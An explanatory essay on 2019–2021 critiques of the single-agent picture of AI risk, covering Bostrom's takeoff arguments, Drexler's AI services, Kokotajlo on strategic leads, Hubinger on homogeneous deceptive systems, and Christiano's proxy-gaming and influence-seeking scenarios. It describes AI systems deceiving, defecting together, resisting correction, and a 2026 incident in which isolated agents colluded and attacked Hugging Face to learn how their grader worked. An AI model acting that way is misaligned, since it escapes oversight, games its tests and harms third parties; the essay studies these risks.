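# Critiques of the single-agent picture of AI risk, 2019 to 2021

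## The single-agent picture of AI risk before 2019

Research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) studies how advanced AI systems could kill, disempower or permanently harm humanity, and how to prevent this. Two of the field's best-known early statements, a 2008 chapter by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, centre on a scenario in which one AI system improves very quickly, becomes more powerful than every rival and government, and from then on its goals determine what happens on Earth. On this view, safety means getting that system's goals right. Between 2019 and 2021, Paul Christiano, Andrew Critch, David Krueger and a few others objected that this left out failures that can arise among many AI systems, companies and states.

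### Basic terms

An existential catastrophe is an event that wipes out humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Examples include a pandemic with no survivors and a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) covers only extinction, because extinction is more concrete and people more readily agree that it matters.

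In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) calls a future with advanced AI "unipolar" if it has just one superpower and "multipolar" if it has several AI-enabled ones. The world would be unipolar if one laboratory's system ran every army and power grid, and multipolar if the United States, China and four companies all had systems of about equal strength.

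Takeoff is the transition to very powerful AI. A fast takeoff lasts days to months. For example, a system might match its engineers in March and outthink all of them together by April. A slow takeoff lasts years to decades, more like the spread of electricity. The textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, distinguishes takeoff speed from timelines, which are easily confused with it. A timeline is the wait until transformative AI arrives, and takeoff speed is how fast AI advances after that. Someone can expect no transformative AI before 2060 and still expect a fast takeoff.

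"Alignment" is the loosest of these terms. Roughly, an aligned system does what people want, though writers differ over which people. Christiano promoted a narrower term, "intent alignment", which concerns only what the system is trying to do for its operator. A travel assistant that mistakenly books a flight to the wrong Portland is intent-aligned but bad at its job. An assistant that steers its user towards whichever airline pays it a commission is not intent-aligned, even if the trip goes well.

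### Why one system was supposed to win

The single-agent picture starts from a 1965 idea that Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, credit to the mathematician I. J. Good. Good proposed that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. They would then find further improvements and soon far surpass human intelligence. Good called this the intelligence explosion.

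In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) expressed the idea as a schematic equation, dI/dt = O/R, where I is the system's intelligence, O is "optimization power" (the skilled effort that goes into improving the system) and R is "recalcitrance" (how hard the system is to improve further). At first, human programmers supply nearly all the effort. The system supplies more as it grows more capable, and at what Bostrom calls the crossover, it begins to supply more than everybody else combined. After that, each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next gain.

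If recalcitrance stays constant and the system does all the work on itself, the equation gives exponential growth. Bostrom also worked through a steeper case, in which a system doubles in capability every 18 months under roughly constant outside effort. This implies that recalcitrance is falling in inverse proportion to the system's power. If that pattern continues past the crossover, the next doubling takes only 7.5 months, and the system is a thousand times more capable within 17.9 months. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low around the human level because a project could buy more computers for a program that had proved itself, and a newly literate machine could read the whole Internet. But he offered the curves only as illustrations and conceded that the real shape of recalcitrance was poorly understood, so although he rated a slow takeoff less likely, he did not exclude it.

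To argue for a single winner, Bostrom also needs the notion of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one project to achieve complete world domination. How large that lead must be depends on the competition. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might be nowhere near sufficient today.

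Bostrom then compared the likely length of a takeoff with the gaps between rivals in six twentieth-century technology races, from the fission bomb to the multiple-warhead missile. The runner-up trailed by roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. A takeoff that lasted days would be over before a competitor one month behind had begun its own. If takeoff took several decades, several projects might remain close together even if the leader had a five-year head start.

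The cases in between are harder to judge, but Bostrom argued that acceleration favours the leader in them. Suppose that the climb from human level to strong superintelligence takes a year, with nine months before the crossover and three after, and that one project starts six months ahead of the next. Their takeoffs overlap, but the leader reaches strong superintelligence three months before its pursuer reaches the crossover. Shulman (2011) had similarly argued that in an AI arms race between states, a rival only a few months behind could be many technological generations behind, perhaps far enough for the leader to disarm it safely even if it had nuclear weapons.

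Bostrom accepted that rivals can hold a leader back by copying it, and that governments can tax, break up or seize a successful firm. He thought copying might hold the leader back less as the gap grew, because a rival too far behind cannot use what it copies. He also thought an AI system would leak less information than a company does, because its parts need not have private interests and it has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe.

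The winner might not use its lead. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 but did not use it to conquer the world. In 1946 it proposed international control of nuclear technology in the Baruch Plan, which Stalin rejected. Bostrom listed several reasons people and states hold back in such a position. They see diminishing returns in having more, follow rules that forbid certain acts, doubt that an unprecedented move will work, fear that their fellow conspirators will turn on them next, and want to avoid losing lives and money. He judged that each restraint might be weaker for a superintelligent machine. A unified agent has no fellow conspirators, and enough technological superiority would let it take over with few losses.

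The result would be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The term covers a dominant AI or a tyranny, but also a world democracy or a set of self-enforcing global norms. Whether a singleton is good or bad therefore depends on the goals of whatever forms it.

Yudkowsky (2008) had reached much the same conclusion six years earlier with a shorter argument. *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* described a "first-mover effect", in which the future depends mainly on whichever mind first crosses some threshold of intelligence. His precedent was humans, who got there slightly sooner than their close relatives, chimpanzees, and ended up with all the technology. He also described, as speculation, how an AI that could predict how proteins fold might order custom molecules and have its own molecular manufacturing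 within about a week.

Yudkowsky based a strategy on this. Some plans need everyone's cooperation, some need most people's, and some need only one competent group. He put AI safety in the last class because of a first-mover effect, which means someone has to get a "Friendly" AI right only once and in one place. But they must do it on the first attempt, before anyone builds a worse one. The goals are also hard to specify. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, from his debate with the economist Robin Hanson that same year, Yudkowsky wrote that English sentences such as "make people happy" cannot describe a Friendly AI's values, and that testing cannot guarantee them.

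He also argued for planning around a single winner even if you doubt there will be one, because plans made for slow growth fail catastrophically if intelligence jumps, while work done for a sharp jump should still be useful if growth is slow. That is a reasonable hedge as long as the skills for making one machine safe carry over to a world with many, an assumption that later critics disputed.

The single-agent picture depends mostly on how fast AI capability changes, as Christiano argued in 2014. He was commenting on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. Discussing an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, he noted that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output. He also thought governments were more likely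 to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to steal everybody else's. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability would give someone a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise, but otherwise he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

### Three assumptions that travel together

The single-agent picture of AI risk contains at least three separate claims: that one system will dominate, that the problem is how one human instructs one machine, and that disaster comes from an agent with a plan.

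The conclusion of the argument just given, that one system would dominate, depends on takeoff speed and the difficulty of copying. Someone who rejects it may still fear scheming machines, but would expect several of them, perhaps bargaining with each other over what to do about humans.

There is less argument for the idea that one human instructs one machine. Bostrom asked whose wishes would control the winning project. His example was the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak and answered to an army, which answered to a government, which answered to an electorate of roughly a tenth of the world's adults. Technical researchers have often reduced all these people to a single operator with a single set of preferences, and Critch and Krueger later questioned whether that simplification was adequate. Whether a machine has one operator is a separate question from whether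 one machine dominates. If the United States, China and the European Union jointly built the only superintelligence on Earth, the world would be unipolar, but that would not settle what the machine should do when its three owners disagreed.

Bostrom's takeover scenario is the clearest example of an agent with a plan. It has four phases. First, researchers build a "seed" AI that can improve itself. The AI then becomes better at AI design than its programmers, and its abilities grow rapidly. Next it prepares in secret, and finally it acts in the open. In every phase after the first, the AI drives events toward its own goal. Many real disasters happen without anyone intending them. For example, a fishing fleet can empty a sea of fish even though every skipper would prefer it full, and stopping the worst offender would not prevent this.

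The three claims are logically independent, so a critic can reject one and accept the others. The critics of 2019 to 2021 did not all reject the same ones, which explains much of their disagreement with each other.

### Exceptions before 2019

Hanson had disputed the idea of a single winner from the start. In late 2008, he and Yudkowsky debated online whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities so quickly that it left everyone else behind. Hanson doubted this because he thought progress came from many small innovations scattered over many firms. Since firms trade with and copy one another, he expected the whole economy to speed up together.

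Bostrom devoted a chapter of *Superintelligence* to multipolar outcomes. Much of it is about economics. He argued that if employers can copy digital workers cheaply, wages fall towards the cost of running one more copy, and people who live by their labour are in trouble even if no machine attacks them. He also asked whether a singleton might form after a multipolar start.

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to develop AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team in the model can move faster by taking fewer safety precautions, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. The danger can rise when there are more teams, when there is more enmity between them and, more surprisingly, when they know how capable they all are. The risk comes from competition, but the disaster is still caused by one team deploying one unsafe system.

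The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander went further from the standard story. *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) is about systems that all their participants hate but keep going, and Alexander uses the name Moloch for whatever perpetuates them. That essay has little directly to do with AI, but *Ascended Economy* (2016), which does concern AI, imagines a self-contained network of companies that runs without humans and gradually stops serving their values. Critch later counted both essays, along with the work on races, as earlier successes in thinking about risks that do not depend on any particular agent. He complained that such ideas came mostly from the humanities and social sciences, and that few people working on the technical side of existential risk had taken them up.

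### The texts of 2019 to 2021

- January 2019: Eric Drexler, *Reframing Superintelligence*, on advanced AI as a collection of services.
- February 2019: Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, *Thinking About Risks From AI*, on structural risk.
- 17 March 2019: Paul Christiano, *What failure looks like*, on gradual loss of control.
- 23 August 2019: Daniel Kokotajlo, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, a defence of the one-winner scenario.
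- December 2019: Jesse Clifton, the first parts of a research agenda on cooperation and conflict between powerful AI systems.
- 11 June 2020: Critch and Krueger, ARCHES, on many people delegating to many systems.
- 19 November 2020: Andrew Critch, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*.
- December 2020: Allan Dafoe and colleagues, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*.
- March 2021: Critch, the post on robust agent-agnostic processes.
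- 7 April 2021: Christiano, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*.
- 8 June 2021: Sam Clarke and colleagues, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*.

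## Drexler's AI services and the case that one winner could still emerge

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, published the first of the 2019 critiques, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019). He argued that AI could become able to do almost anything without anyone building a single machine that can. General capability could come instead from a large and growing collection of services, each with a limited job, including some that develop new services. Drexler called this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS.

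Drexler's picture of AI services doesn't require a single winner. But one company might own the best services and pull far ahead of the rest, and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote about such leads in 2019. Many systems might also be no safer than one if they are all copies of the same model, a scenario Evan Hubinger wrote about in 2020.

### General intelligence without a general agent

*Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) describes a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a specific task, using bounded resources in bounded time. One of Drexler's examples is machine translation. A system that knows a lot about medicine and law will translate better, and it might become superhuman at the job. But it has nothing left to do once it has translated a contract. Drexler concluded that developers can give a system a narrow purpose without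 limiting its knowledge.

Drexler's argument starts from how people make AI today. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), a slide presentation, he explained that AI systems come from research and development, and that they perform tasks. Over time they will perform more of the tasks that humans do now. Research and development also consists of tasks, such as preparing data, proposing a design and running tests, so AI can take over more and more of it. AI technology then improves faster, and the better technology speeds up the next round. If this continues, there is eventually a service for nearly everything, because existing services can help build any that are missing. In this sense, Drexler wrote, the "C" in CAIS does the work of the "G" in AGI (artificial general intelligence). In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2018 EA Global talk, he said he wanted a new term because people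 who say AGI usually mean an AGI agent.

Drexler allowed for an intelligence explosion, but he pictured many tools improving the technology as a whole rather than Bostrom's single system improving itself. Agents can exist in Drexler's world as products that people build for a purpose, but progress does not depend on them.

Drexler also argued that highly capable AI services should arrive before a runaway AGI does. A runaway AGI has to become very good at AI research before it becomes dangerous in other ways, but anyone who has a system that good at AI research can immediately use it for ordinary research and development. People would therefore have highly capable services to help them when a runaway agent appeared. In Bostrom's takeover story, by contrast, the programmers have nothing comparable to the machine that has just surpassed them.

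Drexler then questioned why a very intelligent system would want power. Bostrom and others had combined the orthogonality thesis with the idea of instrumental convergence. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Instrumental convergence holds that a wide range of goals give an agent reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Drexler pointed out that the first idea weakens the second. If any goal is possible, a system can have a small one, such as translating one document by noon, which gives it little reason to seek control of a power grid. He also argued that a collection of services does not turn into one big agent. Each service can act rationally on its own task without the whole collection maximising anything, just as shopkeepers on a street can each run their shops sensibly without a shared plan.

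Drexler expected people to stay in charge, partly because they would lose little by doing so. He separated basic AI research, which can run very fast, from applications that act on the world. Humans can watch and guide the research from outside the loop without slowing it down. A planning service can offer its client several options, with the projected costs, benefits and risks of each, and leave the choice to the client. Drexler therefore thought competition gave firms and states little incentive to hand their strategic decisions to AI.

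Drexler rejected two of the three assumptions behind the single-agent picture. He denied that general capability has to be concentrated in one dominant system and that advanced AI has to be an agent with its own plan. He gave less attention to whose instructions the services should follow when people disagree, a question that became central in Critch and Krueger's work on many people delegating to many systems.

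Drexler warned that AI services could still cause harm. They could empower bad actors, disrupt societies, produce seductive or addictive applications, and make a dangerous AGI agent easier to build. He also warned that competition might favour systems whose messages appeal to people for perverse reasons. He thought more study was needed on how to stop agent-like behaviour from emerging among services.

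An early response, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), called the ideas important but questioned many of the conclusions. One weak point is Drexler's claim that AGI agents offer no compelling value over services. A later commenter objected that someone who just wants more money would pay a great deal for an agent that could earn it by any means it found, with hardly any supervision. Separate services don't give that customer the same thing.

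By 2026 the leading companies were selling services and agents in the same product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a single model that can fill in online forms, update customer records, analyse scientific data, create a website, and install and test software autonomously. In simulations on a benchmark of computer tasks, the model scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task. A customer can use it as a service in Drexler's sense by giving it a limited task that ends. But Drexler expected broad ability to come from combining many focused components, whereas this one general model does all these jobs, often by acting on its own for a while. Four years after his report, Drexler thought its abstract model fitted reality quite well, though large language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated.

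Drexler seems to have been right to separate learning from competence. Bostrom's seed AI learns and improves as it goes, while in Drexler's account a developer can gather experience from many deployed systems and do the learning centrally. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, reported on a test in which models played a complex board game repeatedly. The researchers saw little evidence that the models learned from experience. Very capable systems can apparently still be poor at improving as they work, at least for now.

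### How large a lead has to be

Even if nobody builds a runaway agent, the company or country with the best AI might get far enough ahead to dominate everyone else. Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) argued that a modest lead might be enough for this even if progress is gradual.

Kokotajlo used "soft takeoff" to mean something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a country with a 30-year technological lead over its competitors plausibly could not have conquered them for much of human history, but plausibly could have during and after the Industrial Revolution. An army of 1918, with tanks and aircraft, would have had a large advantage over one of 1888. If faster progress proportionally shortens the lead needed for conquest, a takeoff 10 times faster than the Industrial Revolution would require a lead of three years,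 and one 100 times faster would require under four months. Kokotajlo thought leads of that size were reasonably common among technology projects and that one could last through a takeoff.

An obvious objection to the idea that one winner could emerge from a soft takeoff is that no country conquered the world during the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo replied that secrets leaked then because spies had decades to steal from an entire economy, whereas in a soft takeoff one corporation could hoard its ideas and its rivals would have only a few years or months to get them.

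Christiano objected in the comments that a project that refuses to sell its technology earns less, so it can buy less computing power and falls behind competitors that do sell. If its technology made it far more productive than everyone else, it could take over the world simply by selling products. Kokotajlo doubted this, because a firm that grew so large would attract attention and a government would nationalise it, tax it or copy it. He also noted that DeepMind had operated for years without a profit because its parent company funded it. But in an economy growing as fast as the one he imagined, a rich backer could become relatively poor within a few years unless its project sold something.

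Another commenter suggested avoiding the dilemma by selling access to an innovation while keeping the method secret, as Google does with its search engine. This is now common. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, let customers use their best models over the internet but keep the models themselves private. A leader can therefore sell services in Drexler's sense while hoarding in Kokotajlo's sense.

Kokotajlo's historical evidence concerned countries, but his prediction was mostly about projects inside companies. One commenter proposed a fairer comparison, asking whether a single company sent 30 years back in time could gain a decisive advantage for itself or for the country where it landed. Christiano did not dispute the argument as applied to a major world power, and agreed that such a power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily.

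In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, in January 2021, Kokotajlo wrote, "My original argument was wrong." He had mixed up two measures of a project's lead, the number of secret ideas it holds and the time its rivals would need to catch up. He came to see this as his main mistake, and none of the commenters had spotted it.

In Kokotajlo's toy model, a project discovers ideas at a rate proportional to the number it can already use. If every project keeps its ideas secret, each one's stock grows exponentially, as N(t) = N₀eᵏᵗ, where N₀ is the number it starts with and k is the growth rate. Suppose a rival follows the same curve three years behind. The leader always has e³ᵏ times as many ideas, so the gap in ideas keeps widening, but the rival always takes three years to reach the leader's current position. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars that accelerate onto a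 highway three seconds apart and stay three seconds apart as the distance between them grows.

A project gets many of its ideas from outside. If the leader discovers only 10% of its new ideas itself and takes 90% from public research, its rivals get that 90% as well. The leader's advantage in ideas still grows slightly, but its advantage in time shrinks greatly because public research speeds up its rivals too.

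To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose the leader has 300 secret ideas and its rivals gain 100 a year, so they are three years behind. If AI then makes research ten times faster, the rivals gain 1,000 a year, and the same 300 ideas give the leader a lead of less than four months. The leader needs 2,700 more to restore its three-year lead. If it makes and hides a tenth of all new discoveries, it adds about 110 a year and takes about 24 years to get there, while a 30% share adds about 430 a year and shortens that to a little over six years.

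Kokotajlo still thought that 30% would probably be enough, if a single corporation did that share of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. The arithmetic above makes this look less likely, although it leaves out the compounding in his model. He also still believed that faster progress shortens the lead a winner needs and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are reasonably common.

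A commenter on the review replied that its title claim still held, since a soft takeoff can produce a winner. Kokotajlo agreed, but said that his corrected argument pointed to nearly the opposite conclusion, because a strong automatic force works against a single winner to the extent that progress is spread across many projects. Another suggestion was that spying and leaks might not speed up as much as research does, which would make hoarding easier than in the past. He agreed and thought a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely this time than in earlier accelerations, but he didn't know whether the effect was large enough to make his original argument work. He added that a corporation could win without fighting a government, since it might take one over through lobbying and activism made more powerful by AI.

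Most measured leads from 2023 to 2026 were short. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models led after it, up to June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. In *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, The Decoder interpreted the shorter leads as much fiercer competition, with smaller and faster steps between leaders.

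Developers keep the lead for longer than their models do, because a company often replaces its own leading model with a better one. On Epoch's scores, OpenAI led from April 2025, when it released o3, until Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it seven months later. OpenAI regained the lead within four weeks with GPT-5.2.

OpenAI was in the lead for seven months, but its lead was shorter than that, because rivals took less than seven months to match what it already had. Google passed GPT-5's score 103 days after the model's release, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 passed GPT-5.2 Pro after 56 days. The first gap is slightly below 0.3 years, the bottom of Kokotajlo's range, and the second is well below it. He thought a lead that short would be enough only if progress were about 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution.

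The gap between countries is wider. According to Epoch AI, American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. A seven-month lead falls within Kokotajlo's range, so his argument looks stronger for states than for companies, much as Christiano had allowed. But capability still spreads quickly. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

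Small differences at the top of these rankings mean little. In June 2026, ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place by one point, but in Epoch's later data OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead again by 0.29 points, well within the margin of error. On a different index, Artificial Analysis (2026) showed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 in early September. Epoch also dates each lead from a model's release, which is a more serious problem for testing Kokotajlo's argument. If a company kept its best system and ideas to itself, as he feared, its real lead would be longer than the published one.

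### Many copies of one model

By the time of his review, Kokotajlo worried less about one project winning than about powerful AI systems uniting against humans, which he considered a version of what Christiano had called correlated automation failure. Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had just given a reason why many systems might go wrong together. His *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020) is about how similar the AI systems in a takeoff will be, which he thought mattered more than the takeoff's speed.

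Hubinger expected AI systems to be very similar to one another. A developer that has trained one model can run many copies of it, and he thought other organisations would probably imitate a successful approach, even one with known safety problems. The systems would then probably be nearly all aligned or nearly all misaligned.

If Hubinger is right, systems that share most of their design, or even the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), should cooperate easily, so wars and failed bargains between AIs would be less of a worry. But misaligned systems would cooperate easily too. He was thinking of deceptive systems, which behave well in training while they pursue some other goal. If they all had similar goals, they could wait for the best moment and defect together, and people would get no "warning shot", a smaller failure that alerts them in time to respond. The first advanced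 system would also matter a great deal, because later ones would tend to share its faults.

Hubinger's argument restores much of the single-agent picture without assuming that there is only one agent. Like Yudkowsky, he concluded that somebody must get the first powerful AI right on the first attempt, but he applied this even to a world with a slow takeoff and many companies.

One commenter asked what was supposed to be homogeneous. Two systems can use the same algorithms but differ in their fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular use. The commenter expected alignment to depend heavily on fine-tuning, which would differ from task to task. Hubinger replied that once a model is general enough, fine-tuning mostly determines which task it does. He did not expect fine-tuning to change whether the model was really trying to do what people wanted, though he was fairly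 uncertain about this.

The same commenter doubted that similar systems would cooperate so easily, since humans are built very much alike and still fight. Even two identical systems could clash if each pursued its own user's interests or its own survival. Hubinger accepted that aligned systems working for different people might have conflicting aims, but considered this much less dangerous than bargaining between an aligned system and a misaligned one.

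They argued longest about warning shots. The critic gave the example of an AI that deceives a chief executive into handing over all of a company's money, which would be a warning shot even if the AI couldn't take over the world. Another participant answered that the executive would try to get the money back and shut the system down, so an AI that understood its position would hold off. If AI systems learn to deceive, and to judge their own chances, before they are able to take over, their first serious attempt might succeed. The critic replied that humans deceive each other all the time without being able to take over the world, and that there was no reason to expect AI to be different. Part of the disagreement was about what "warning shot" meant, since the critic counted a deceptive model caught in training, while Hubinger had been thinking of harm in the real world.

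A hacking incident in July 2026 provided some evidence of how systems from one developer behave as a group. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated it with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents' main motive seems to have been learning how the program that scored their test worked.

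This seems to support Hubinger's expectation that closely related systems would cooperate easily. It seems to weaken Drexler's view that people can readily prevent collusion among AI systems, although he had said that preventing it depended on conditions, and the agents here had found a way to communicate with each other.

However, roughly 500 of the agents did not join the attack. The *Brief independent investigation* quotes one that noticed another agent uploading harmful files to Hugging Face, judged this malicious and decided not to take part. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that several models were involved, so differences between models might explain some of this. Whatever the reason, the outcome differed from Hubinger's expectation that either all the systems would defect at once or none would.

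In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot and added that it might be the last. AI systems did misbehave together long before they could have taken over the world. But Hubinger's prediction was about systems that hide a long-term goal until they are strong enough to achieve it. Agents that break into a company to learn how a test is scored have a much more immediate goal and less reason to wait.

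## Christiano's "What failure looks like"

Paul Christiano's short blog post *What failure looks like* (March 2019), published two months after Drexler's report, describes how people might lose control of a world full of useful AI systems without any single machine taking over. Christiano, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, thought the familiar picture of a malicious system that surprises its makers was probably wrong. He assumed that AI improves over several years, that firms and governments come to rely on it, and that nobody has solved intent alignment.

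In Part I of the post, AI systems pursue measurable goals so effectively that society drifts away from what people care about. In Part II, some systems have learned to seek influence, and they eventually use it against the people who deployed them.

### Getting what you measure

Suppose a campaigner wants Bob to vote for Alice. The campaigner can try different messages and keep whichever works, or build a model of Bob's behaviour and search it for something that would win his vote. Both methods need only a result that can be measured soon. Helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder, because the answer depends on whether her election would help bring about the kind of society he wants, and nobody can test that by repeated trial and error.

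Christiano's other examples include that reducing reported crimes is easier than preventing crime, and that raising people's reported satisfaction is easier than helping them live well. Institutions already favour the measurable goal in each case. Machine learning widens the gap because it can try an enormous number of strategies, but only where their success can be measured. Christiano expected human reasoning about the future to become weak compared with the reasoning this trial and error produces.

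People would try to direct the new systems using proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what they want. Companies use profit as a proxy for the value they give their customers, and Christiano thought that profit would eventually come mostly from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors in these companies would try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers would only convince them that they had. Police forces would reduce complaints and make people feel safer by hiding their own failures and intimidating citizens. Legislators would pass laws that seemed to solve problems, while the public became less able to see what the problems were.

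For a while, people could notice such failures and improve the proxies. If complaints stopped being a good guide to safety, for example, a city could survey its residents. But the systems would then optimize for the survey results, and the city would need another correction. Christiano thought that choosing corrections would eventually become too complicated for people, and they would leave it to trial and error as well. That process would need its own measurable goal, perhaps one measured over a longer period, and it could go wrong in the same way.

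In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a whimper", there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong. People really would get richer for a while, and educated observers would disagree about whether things were going well. A country that restricted AI would fall behind economically and militarily.

### How selection opens a gap

An example with invented numbers shows why a good score can be misleading. Suppose a police department's software compares 1,000 patrol plans by how much each reduces complaints. A plan's score is its true value to residents plus an error, which might include complaints that stop because people have given up complaining. Let value and error be independent and normally distributed around zero, with both measured in standard deviations of true value. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution averages about 3.24 standard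 deviations above the mean.

If value and error have equal spreads, the scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 1), or about 1.41, and the winning plan scores about 4.6. Half the variation in scores comes from true value, so on average half of the winner's score is real, and the plan is worth about 2.3. If the spread of the errors is three times that of the values, the standard deviation of the scores rises to √(1 + 9), or about 3.16, and the winner scores about 10.2. But only a tenth of the variation comes from true value, so the department gets a plan worth about 1.0, less than half as much as before, even though its score is more than twice as high.

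A longer search also widens the gap between score and value. With equal spreads and a million plans, the winner scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4. Its score overstates its value by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.3 for the best of 1,000, although residents are better off with the winner from the longer search.

In every case above, the winning plan is better than an average one, though not as good as it looks, so a widening gap is not in itself harmful. The plan does harm only if the things that inflate its score also destroy real value. Suppose the police silence complaints with threats, and each point of error destroys *c* points of real value. With the wider errors, the winner has about 9.2 points of error, so it is worse than a plan picked at random once *c* exceeds about 0.11. With equal spreads, *c* would have to exceed 1.

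Christiano's examples include harms of this kind, since extortion and intimidation hurt people directly. For a catastrophe to be permanent, people must also either fail to notice the harm or be unable to reverse it.

### Why people might not put it right

People often replace bad measures. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019) questioned whether Part I was likely enough to worry about. Sam Clarke's *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020) addressed why society could not get back on course, which Christiano's post had left vague.

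Clarke described five obstacles. A police chief who gives up a predictive system may see reported crime rise and lose their job, even if every chief would prefer that nobody used such systems. Executives who profit from AI can lobby against restrictions on it. The evidence will be ambiguous, because the most easily cited figures will all be improving. Society may come to depend on AI as it now depends on electricity, and may have closed the schools that trained human doctors and lawyers. Finally, the systems may resist correction, because switching them off would lower the scores they are pursuing.

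How well these systems could resist depends on how general they are. A limited service of the kind Drexler described, assigned to minimise complaints by the end of the day, might offer better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system might divide its opponents or cut funding for research into alternatives. Clarke thought humanity's prospects were better with limited services. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, replied that anyone seeking profit or military power has a strong incentive to build systems that make long-term plans in the open world.

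The closest of Clarke's historical precedents is the colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769, the Māori were the only people there. Trade with the British brought guns and metal tools, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars, so each tribe had good reason to trade. In 1848, the British bought more than 30% of New Zealand for the equivalent of about NZ$225,000 today. Once the British had established themselves, they broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars to get more. The case shows how a series of deals that benefit each party can end in a permanent loss of control. But the British had their own aims from the start, so the case is weak evidence about whether systems that pursue proxies for human goals would end up in a similar position.

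Clarke's example of harm done by a proxy was CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and that influences officers' promotion and pay. Officers responded by underreporting crimes. According to a podcast Clarke used as a source, New York's reported crime was down 80% one year, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. Clarke thought it plausible that the pressure had made cities less safe than they would have been without CompStat. By contrast, the pressure on academics to publish distorts research, but much important work still gets done.

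People eventually discovered the manipulation of CompStat, but Clarke worried that machine learning systems would be harder to catch because they are harder to interpret. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, disagreed. He argued that these systems are easier to inspect than human brains, so replacing individual workers with them should not make an institution much harder to understand, though one system that replaced a whole institution might. Another commenter pointed out that you can ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page, but it is hard to find out why Facebook's algorithm showed somebody a post.

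It is also unclear how bad the resulting world would be. Clarke's possibilities ranged from slow human extinction to a world much better than today's that still falls short of what humanity could have achieved. He thought Christiano had in mind something in between, where life is better than now but human values are only one of many forces shaping the future. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, noted that since the Industrial Revolution people have used more proxies and pursued them harder, while life has kept improving. The patrol-plan example allows for that, since true value can rise even as scores increasingly overstate it. But Garfinkel's observation counts against the further assumption that pursuing proxies harder eventually makes people worse off.

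### Systems that seek influence

Part II is about the policies, or patterns of behaviour, that training a machine learning system might produce. Training in effect searches through a huge number of policies, keeping and adjusting whatever scores well. Some of them might tend to preserve and expand their own influence. Christiano compared these to organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth.

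A policy that seeks influence and understands its situation would also score well in training, because good performance gets a system deployed and trusted, so its score cannot distinguish it from a policy that does what people want. Christiano said he didn't know how often training would produce an influence-seeking policy. He worried because many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its designers intended is much more specific. He was somewhat reassured that training changes policies gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. But if a later system still misunderstood its goal slightly, making it more influence-seeking could raise its score as much as correcting the misunderstanding would. On balance, Christiano found it very plausible that training would produce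 influence-seeking by default.

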